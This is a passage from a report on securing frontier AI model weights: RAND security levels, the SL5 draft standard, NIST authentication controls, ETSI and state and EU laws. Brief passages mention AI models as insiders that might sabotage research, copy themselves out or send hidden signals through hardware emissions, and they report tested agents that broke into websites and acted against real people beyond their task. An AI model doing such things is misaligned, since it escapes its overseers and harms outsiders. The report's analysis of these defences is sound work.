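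The SL5 limit would allow 600 gigabytes of a terabyte model to leave in a year, compared with 50 under SL4, but it applies to a completely isolated network and also counts disks and paper documents, and several people have to approve every transfer. RAND's figures for individual researchers are harder to defend. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte each for perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could remove the whole terabyte in 20 months, or a 100-gigabyte version in two.

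Serving the public is a bigger problem. At roughly four bytes per token, 50 gigabytes a year allows about 34 million tokens a day, enough for 34,000 people to receive 1,000 tokens each. A service with 100 million such users would need nearly 3,000 separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

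Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of the problem by designing for internal research instead of a public service. They also suggest sending out less data, for example only the model's results without its intermediate reasoning. The limit on outgoing data has to be physical, so that it still holds if an intruder takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. The method depends on the model being much larger than its output, so it would stop working if small models became dangerous.

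### Screening staff

The people who run these systems could also misuse them. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. It cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. That supports training staff to report concerns, though colleagues apparently had nothing to report in the other 60% or so.

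Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Higher levels add interviews with employees and their references, and require employees to report foreign contacts and travel. The most trusted staff also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Screening at the top level is repeated every 13 months, less often than RAND's six months, but intensive monitoring continues in between.

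When vetting staff, a private company can use only the records the law lets it see. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit monitoring, and it isn't clear how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without government help.

They also count AI models as possible insiders, because a model could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. The defenses against states cover much of this threat, but the first draft has no measures specifically for it. OpenAI has begun monitoring all agentic uses of its Astra model, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team that can interrupt risky actions.

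### The SL5 Standard

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI developers. The draft's acknowledgments name the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

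Version 0.1, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. It covers just the requirements that take years to prepare, and a complete SL5 system would need many more.

Physical protections for buildings come first because they are hard to add to a finished data center. Everything connected to the protected network belongs in a "Red Zone", a sealed space with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, since the equipment's electromagnetic emissions can reveal data. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The machines that hold the weights also need shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might learn to send hidden messages by varying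 the machines' emissions.

Chips take just as long. Before finalizing a design, manufacturers have to build in features such as memory that the host computer can't read, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to have them added. Staffing is also slow because vetting depends on interviewers, procedures and legal advice that most companies don't yet have.

Inside the Red Zones, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network that run only tested and signed code. Researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run elsewhere on the protected network, in a confined environment. Each enclave must fit in one building, and large transfers between buildings must travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training a single model across several sites, unless developers can make it work with, say, one delivery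 of disks a day. The task force lists this among its unresolved problems.

A government normally accredits secure facilities of this kind, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer does it. The schedule may also be too slow. The standard is meant mainly for developers close to automating AI research, and OpenAI expects that automation by 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI building its own successor might be only one or two years away. If either forecast is right, developers could need SL5 before the task force expects it to be available.

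### Research secrets

These measures do little to protect a developer's research know-how. A two-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 18 seconds to transfer out at 400 kilobytes an hour, and an employee could just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to these secrets, with 44 attack techniques and five "insight security levels".

The secrets are valuable because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so a thief who learned several years' worth of methods could save a great deal of computing. The experts consulted for the study thought every class of attacker could exploit people, including employees who say too much at conferences or social events.

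The main defense is compartmentalization, where each person learns only the part of a project they need. This can slow research, because researchers often make progress by discussing each other's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels to disrupt daily work more than weight security does, because a company can restrict access to a file but can't control every conversation. A developer may reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods, although stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

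### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, the third step on its scale. It also promises research on unconventional defenses against the strongest attackers, and it launched this research by April 2026. Finally, it promises to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misbehavior by people or models.

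The industry recommendations go further, calling for security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. At the research threshold, they also call for controls that apply to every insider, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised in its previous policy to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that if a careful developer paused, it would fall behind and the least careful developers would set the pace.

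Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. For automated research, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, while the SL5 Task Force recommends SL5. Anthropic's goal is that even users backed by the strongest states should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, whether through its products or stolen weights. By RAND's definitions, SL4 would not achieve that against a state's top-priority operations.

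In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, the safeguards must be in place during development, which matters for weights because a thief can take them before the model's release. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, with an internal group advising and a board committee overseeing.

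According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version did not specify what OpenAI would have to do if a model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that the model Astra might meet that threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

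The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's scale, and recommended higher security levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research.

Outside estimates of developers' security levels are vague. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that companies already had many of the listed safeguards, especially those at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most leading developers might already follow the basic practices for protecting research secrets. Neither study rates individual companies. It seems reasonable to assume that the leading developers have most of the SL2 safeguards and some of the SL3 ones, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

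### Whether a company can keep out a state

Some critics consider the higher levels pointless because no company can withstand a determined state. RAND's evidence partly supports them. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable state. Hackers have broken into US intelligence agencies, which have far more experience with such attacks than any AI developer. A company also has little defense against its own government, and RAND's list of attack techniques includes a military takeover.

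The usual reply is that protection can make theft more expensive even if it can't prevent it. Even the strongest states reserve billion-dollar operations for a few targets, so a developer that reaches SL4 would force a state to choose between stealing its weights and pursuing other top priorities. Protection can also slow theft, and a model that takes 20 months to steal may be out of date by the time the theft is complete.

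RAND also requires two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two would be 9%, through four 0.8% and through eight less than 0.01%. Real layers are never fully independent, and one bribed administrator might be able to switch off several of them.

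States reuse their tools and secret access, so another operation costs them much less than developing those capabilities did. They are also more likely to spend one of their few billion-dollar operations on a more valuable model. Raising the cost of an attack should therefore protect an ordinary commercial model quite well, but it may not protect one that can automate AI research. RAND and the SL5 Task Force both expect that companies may need government help to protect such a model.

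## How technical security baselines are written

AI developers write their own security promises and can change them, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment to pause. A shared standard is harder to change, and outsiders can hold several companies to the same wording. In the United States, many such standards draw on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of controls from which each organization selects what it needs.

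A requirement such as MFA for administrators goes through up to four stages before it becomes a working rule. The catalog provides the wording. A baseline selects the requirement based on how much harm a failure could cause, and an overlay may adapt it to one kind of system. The organization's own plan then states how its staff will meet it.

### One control in the catalog

The catalog sorts controls into families with two-letter codes. IA stands for identification and authentication, and IA-2 covers an organization's own users, meaning employees and the contractors it treats like employees. IA-2 would apply to Dorota, the hypothetical researcher, while a separate control for outside users would cover a ChatGPT subscriber.

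The current wording of IA-2 appears in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, a preview page from the US government's program for approving cloud services. Its main sentence requires an organization to "uniquely identify and authenticate" its users and to connect each identity with the processes that act for that user. It doesn't mention a second factor. A team that shares one administrator password fails the first requirement, because nobody can tell which of them signed in. The second requirement matters for AI agents, and for jobs like Dorota's that run all night under a service account, because the organization must still be able to trace the job back to her.

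Security baselines add multi-factor authentication (MFA) through enhancements, which are numbered additions that make a control stricter. Some enhancements contain blanks for the organization to fill in, so the same text can apply to both a payroll office and a weapons laboratory.

| Enhancement | Requirement | Blanks to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| IA-2(1) | MFA for privileged accounts, such as administrators' | None |
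| IA-2(2) | MFA for all other accounts | None |
| IA-2(6) | One factor comes from a separate device | Which accounts, which kinds of access, how strong the device must be |
| IA-2(8) | Sign-in resists replay, the reuse of a recorded sign-in | Which accounts |

None of the four prohibits codes that a fake sign-in page can relay. A single-use code counts as replay-resistant even if an attacker can relay it. FedRAMP closes this gap by adding, in IA-2 and both general MFA enhancements, that the authentication "must be phishing-resistant", in line with current CISA guidance.

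Even a carefully worded requirement can be read in more than one way. IA-2(6) requires a device separate from "the system gaining access", which could mean the user's own computer or the system she is trying to reach. Under the first reading, an assessor would reject a phishing-resistant key built into the user's laptop but might accept a phone that receives text-message codes, which can be phished. Under the second, an assessor would accept the laptop.

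Other controls in the IA family cover problems that MFA can't. For IA-4(4), FedRAMP has cloud companies identify which users are contractors and which are foreign nationals. These labels would help a developer find every contractor who can reach a restricted model, though they don't block access themselves. IA-5 requires organizations to change a shared account's credentials whenever someone leaves the group. Applying the same rule to shared API keys would stop former employees from using saved copies.

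### Baselines, overlays and plans

To choose a baseline under NIST's method, an organization first rates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, if someone altered it, or if the system stopped working. Each rating is low (limited harm), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic), and the highest of the three sets the baseline. Suppose a federal agency wants a chat assistant for the staff who process benefit claims. Leaked or altered claimants' records would cause serious harm, while a day's outage would cause only limited harm, so the system gets the moderate baseline.

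Administrators need multi-factor authentication whichever baseline applies. STIGViewer's *Multi-factor Authentication to Privileged Accounts*, an entry in an online guide to security rules, shows this requirement, IA-2(1), in all three baselines. The baseline has more effect on how strong the factors must be. FedRAMP has three versions of IA-5, apparently one per baseline, which refer to levels 1, 2 and 3 of NIST's identity guidelines. A password alone can meet level 1, but IA-2(1) rules it out for administrators, so reading only one of the two controls gives the wrong idea of what the agency has to do.

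An overlay, such as the draft SL5 Standard, changes the selection of security controls for a particular kind of system. It can start from a baseline or stand alone.

The organization's own plan comes last. The US Department of Education (2025) first issued its identification and authentication standard in January 2022, combining NIST's controls, the department's own values for the blanks in those controls, and its existing policies. By October it had revised the standard twice, the second time to include MFA requirements from a White House memo issued almost nine months earlier, in January.

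Requirements can also weaken as organizations adopt them. NIST's IA-2(1) begins with "Implement". In Tarleton State University's *IA-2(1): Identification and Authentication (Organizational Users)*, MFA "should be implemented based on documented risk management decisions", and the university makes it compulsory only for systems that hold confidential or critical data. An administrator of a system with neither can apparently log in without a second factor. Tarleton's university system also set an earlier deadline for the control (September 2021) than the state of Texas did (November 2024).

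### NIST's profile and overlays for AI

NIST is still working on two adaptations of its general security guidance to AI. The more general one, the Cyber AI Profile, is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists the results a security program should achieve. A profile picks out what matters most in the Framework for one sector or technology. The Framework calls for users, services and hardware to be authenticated, for example, but doesn't specify how.

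Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* on December 16, 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST accepted comments until the end of January 2026 and at that time referred to a "next and final version". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop held that month, came out in August. It refers to a "next draft", so another round before the final text seems likely. Participants requested consistent AI terms and worked use cases, and asked how stable the profile would be over time.

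The second project adapts individual SP 800-53 controls and will cover access in more detail. It began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST renamed it on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not indicate a change in content. It also gives SI two meanings, because SP 800-53 already used that code for system and information integrity.

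NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chat assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

The predictive overlay comes first. Its two examples are a model that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants' résumés. The overlay for developers, which would apply most directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, comes third, and a joint volume on single and multiple agents comes last.

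| Text | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 catalog and its three baselines | Published | Catalog page updated May 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft | December 2025; comments closed January 2026 |
| AI overlays: overview and predictive AI (IR 8605, 8605A) | Annotated outline | January 2026; full drafts due by June 2026 |
| AI overlays: generative AI, developers, agents (IR 8605B to D) | Planned | Final versions due in 2027, if resources allow |

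NIST published the concept paper for the overlays in August 2025. More than 14 months later, the target date for the first full drafts had passed, and the project page still had only that paper and the January outline.

In its outline, NIST (2026) uses 11 example controls to show how an overlay works. Six are additions to the moderate baseline, including one against exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. The other five are already in the baseline, and NIST adapts them to AI. It does not change the wording of any of the 11 controls. It suggests a value for one blank, on how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and otherwise adds explanation.

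Least privilege, control AC-6, is one of the five. The added text extends it from people to services, AI agents and data pipelines. NIST advises organizations to "consider" giving each training pipeline, each service that runs a model and each monitoring agent its own identity. It also calls for limiting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The AI platforms take the same approach with workload identity, but an organization can consider this approach, decide against it and still have followed NIST's advice.

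The outline lists 48 further candidates, and none of the 59 controls comes from the identification and authentication family. NIST says the list is incomplete and assumes that organizations have already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes MFA for administrators. That may explain the omission, though AC-6 is also in the baseline and NIST still thought it needed adapting. IA-2 would seem to need adapting at least as much once the overlays cover agents, because its main sentence applies to processes that act for a user.

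The assumption of moderate impact suits a résumé scanner but is too low for a leading developer, because the theft of weights for a model that can help build weapons would be catastrophic, which is NIST's definition of high impact. A leading developer's weights are already worth stealing during training, although the outline suggests that exfiltration may matter less at that stage. NIST has asked for comments on the moderate baseline and intends to revisit it, and the developers' volume could use a different one.

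### What other texts require

The clearest statement on MFA for AI systems predates both NIST projects. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance tells organizations to "ensure the use of phishing-resistant multifactor authentication" for access to information and services. It also advises them to watch for fraudulent sign-in attempts, encrypt stored model weights, and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys.

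All of this is advice, although it is worded as commands. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) describes it as best practices for running AI systems that somebody else developed. According to NSA (2024), it is intended for defense companies and owners of national security systems. A developer guarding its own unreleased model is outside that group but can still follow the same advice.

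The European text states weaker requirements with stronger verbs. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) comes from ETSI, a European standards organization that began in telecommunications. The standard's forerunner, an April 2025 technical specification, had 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted the full European standard eight months later, moving considerably faster than NIST.

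Under ETSI's baseline, developers and operators "shall evaluate" their access control frameworks and identify "appropriate measures" to secure APIs, models and data. Where model weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". An AI system must have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The baseline does not mention multi-factor authentication (MFA), so a company could review its sign-in page, conclude that passwords are appropriate, and argue that it has met the access control requirement.

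In ETSI's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and "must" is allowed only in quotations. ETSI requires operators to log what users and systems do but only recommends that they analyze the logs, so a company can conform without anyone reading them. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) blame inadequate monitoring for the late discovery of most of this year's incidents, in which AI systems under test broke into outside websites. Their account implies that log analysis, which ETSI leaves optional, is the more important of the two practices.

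A requirement worded with "shall" binds only those who claim to meet the standard or whose customers or government require them to meet it. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the ETSI text and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Estonia's body, EVS, adopted it at the end of 2025. The EVS catalog entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

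techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to two earlier texts, joint guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025. The UK code also uses "shall", including for the review of access controls, although the code as a whole is voluntary.

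AI companies' customers are more likely to ask about two general schemes that predate all of these. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running a security program. Under its list of controls, secure authentication "shall be implemented" in line with the organization's own access policy, so any decision about MFA belongs in that policy. SOC 2 is an American type of accountants' report on a company's controls. Its access criterion describes a company that "implements" protections sufficient for its own objectives, and the auditor judges whether the company does so. A company can satisfy either scheme with very good or mediocre sign-in security, so a customer who cares about phishing has to read the access policy or the auditor's report. ETSI lists ISO 27001 only as useful background.

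| Text | Operative verb | What it applies to | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, IA-2(1) | "Implement" | MFA for privileged accounts | Federal agencies |
| FedRAMP | "must" | Phishing-resistant MFA | Cloud services that want federal approval |
| NSA | "Ensure" | Phishing-resistant MFA | Nobody |
| NIST's AI overlay outline | "consider" | Separate identities for pipelines and services | Nobody yet |
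| ETSI | "shall" | Review of access controls, with appropriate measures | Organizations that claim conformity |
| UK code | "shall" | Review of access controls | Organizations that sign up to it |
| ISO 27001 | "shall" | Secure authentication under the company's own policy | Certified organizations |
| SOC 2 | "implements" | Access protections that meet the company's own objectives | Companies that commission a report |

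For a company that sells AI services to the US government, the one sentence FedRAMP added therefore gives more protection against phishing than all the mandatory provisions in the European standard.

### Fixed rules or outcomes

Security baselines differ in how much choice they leave to the organization. A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, such as a hardware key for every administrator, while an outcome-based rule requires a result, such as no unauthorized access to model weights, and lets the organization choose how to achieve it.

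Prescriptive rules are easier to check, because an assessor can count security keys. But a company can comply fully with a rule and still lose its data through an API key that the rule never mentioned. Prescriptive rules also become outdated quickly. OpenAI announced a stricter passkey rule for its cyber program within six weeks of the first one taking effect. A similar change to a public standard would have needed a new draft and another round of comments.

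A required outcome doesn't go out of date in this way, but it is hard to enforce before something goes wrong. The most capable intruders often go unnoticed, so a company could fail to protect its weights and sincerely report success for years. FedRAMP's approach to MFA is a sensible compromise. The catalog's wording stays the same for years, while the sentence FedRAMP added refers to whatever CISA currently recommends. The drawback is that a company's obligations can change when CISA edits a fact sheet.

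The incidents of 2026 made this a political argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants lawmakers to build on what security engineers already know. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face intrusion. They think new legislation should address demonstrated risks and stop AI companies from taking "unreasonable risks with the public's security". That standard is closer to an outcome than to a checklist, and established practice would presumably determine what is reasonable.

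McKinney and Python, also at EFF, made the same case in November and added a breach of the Australian healthcare system's website to the list of avoidable failures. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) similarly blames faulty test environments rather than models outsmarting the people overseeing them. He argues that years-old standards would have prevented the failures, and suggests that Congress require companies to report incidents.

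The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on October 12, 2026. In it, AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear during development, before any release. AISI proposes to work out new technical practices and controls with developers and other governments. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

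The two sides disagree about whether companies failed to apply known controls or lacked the controls they needed, and about whether the law should intervene. AISI's own record offers some evidence on the first question. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests and made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Two of them, tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run, are the kind of established practice EFF has in mind. The third, a rethink of how to design the tests themselves, has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary security catalog. This is only one case, but it suggests that established practices would have addressed much of the problem and that something new was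 also needed.

The same case weakens the argument for leaving good practice voluntary. AISI employs specialists in these risks and can call on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, yet it tightened two familiar controls only after an incident. A commercial developer in a hurry has less reason to act early. The US telecommunications agency NTIA had already recommended that federal AI policy not rely entirely on voluntary best practices, and that some measures be compulsory in proportion to risk.

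The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the question five weeks after AISI's proposals. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, enforceable containment during training and internal use, and compulsory incident reporting. A developer that declined to adopt AISI's practices would therefore not currently face any of these measures.

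## Laws and government agreements that require security

California and the European Union already have laws that require AI developers to address the security of their models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary promises. Few of these texts name a particular safeguard. The clearest exception is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists multi-factor authentication (MFA).

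Some laws require a company to publish its security practices, while others require those practices to be adequate. A developer that lets employees access its model weights with only a password can satisfy a publication requirement by saying so on its website. If the law requires adequate security, a regulator can object that a password alone is not enough.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires on access and weights | Names MFA? | Dates |
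|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with very large models and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow their own practices for securing unreleased weights | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar developers whose models reach New York | Much the same as California | No | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access | Not in published summaries | January 1, 2027, possibly later for some duties |
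| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Have adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | A detailed list of safeguards, or equivalents | Yes | Published July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate cybersecurity throughout the system's life | No | Originally August 2026; delay proposed |
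| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Nothing on their own security | No | June 2, 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Controls on what models do; no mention of weights in its four layers | No | Signed September 29, 2026; deadlines run to January 31, 2027 |
| October directive | AI companies | Report and fix rogue model behavior | Not reported | October 2026 |

### California's SB 53

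The California law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally capable model but little revenue doesn't have to publish a security plan, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

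A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outside attackers. The law doesn't mention MFA, encryption, background checks or any other specific control.

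The law also doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally covers any weights the developer hasn't made available for download, including those of a model that millions of people use through a website. A narrower reading would cover only models the developer hasn't launched, which would leave out most of the copies in data centers.

Even on the broad reading, the clause covers only some of the ways into an AI system. It covers copying the weights, which transfers them, and planting a backdoor in them, which modifies them. It doesn't cover an intruder who signs in to a vetted partner's account and uses a restricted model, because this neither transfers nor modifies the weights. The clause also doesn't deal with subscribers' accounts or customers' API keys.

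SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. The law doesn't require the company to promise hardware keys, but if its framework promises one for everyone who can reach the weights, exempting contractors breaks the law. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. These could include NIST's controls, but the company decides which standards to use and how closely to follow them.

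A developer can also lower its own standard. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The website could therefore still show a rule almost a month after the company dropped it, but the public justification makes it harder to drop a security promise quietly.

A detailed public account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity, their trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An outsider might therefore learn that a company restricts access to its weights but not how many people have access, which is one of the figures RAND uses to distinguish security levels.

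The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer implements its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This ban is probably more useful for access controls than for most of the ten subjects. It is a matter of judgment whether a company has "adequately" assessed a catastrophic risk, but an investigator can check whether its administrators use hardware keys.

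The rules on reporting incidents have a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not trigger the reporting requirement. The requirement might apply years later, if someone used the stolen copy in an attack and the developer found out. By then it would be too late for the state to warn anyone. The developer could report the theft voluntarily, but it would have commercial reasons not to.

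### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The act was stronger than California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's. As first passed, it required large developers to maintain and publish a safety and security protocol. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the protocol had to include "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections".

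A "reasonable" security standard gives a court or regulator a basis for judging a company, though it doesn't specify any particular controls. A developer that protected its most dangerous model with text-message codes would have had to defend that choice, even if it had disclosed it accurately.

The amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced that article with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. From January 1, 2027, large developers must write, follow and publish a framework that covers, among other subjects, how they secure unreleased model weights, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*. The wording is close to California's. The law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, so a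 company can't avoid it just by having its offices elsewhere.

New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter for security. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that New York has a 72-hour timeline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. New York has also given a financial regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, the power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad and suggests that the department may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has had in cybersecurity. The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires the banks and insurers under its supervision to use MFA. If the department wrote a similar rule for AI developers, New York could have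 a specific MFA requirement without a vote by its legislature.

The Illinois law may be the strictest of the three on weights. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that it requires large developers to "adopt" safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, which means they must actually have them in place. "Unauthorized access" is also broader than California's "modification or transfer" and could include an intruder who reads the weights without copying them.

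That is one lawyer's summary, and other descriptions suggest that the Illinois law is more like the earlier state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the New York and Illinois laws as frameworks inspired by SB 53. If the Illinois law requires only that companies describe and follow their own practices, it will add little security beyond what California already requires.

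Nee gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the same date for the disclosure requirements but treats the duties to publish a framework and undergo outside audits separately, which suggests they may start at a different time.

All three laws also face some political risk. According to Mills, a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and threatened to withhold funding from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these duties stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

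### Disclosure or minimum standards

Supporters of the California approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. To address this dilemma, SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

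In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation instead favors New York's original bill, because it required companies to have reasonable protections and so offered some recourse against those that didn't. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into formal minimum standards and enforce them. An agency could then tighten the standard without waiting for a new law, which would address the main weakness of a fixed statute.

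The case for waiting to legislate is much stronger for defenses against a leading state than for basic security. RAND's experts disagreed about how to stop attacks by such a state, so a law that prescribed defenses today could easily prescribe the wrong ones. But they largely agreed about the basic levels of security, and legislators don't need more evidence about AI to require phishing-resistant sign-in for everyone who can access a frontier model's weights.

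Companies would still have to spend time proving they complied with a requirement like that, and some might do no more than the minimum. These drawbacks seem small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, especially if the law required resistance to phishing and let the company choose the product.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act has no revenue test, and it presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models. A small company with a powerful model can therefore have more obligations under European law than under Californian law.

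The Act doesn't define "adequate". One of its recitals mentions model theft, unauthorized access and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data with measures such as physical and digital access controls. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so a regulator who objected to a company's sign-in system would have to argue that it made the protection inadequate.

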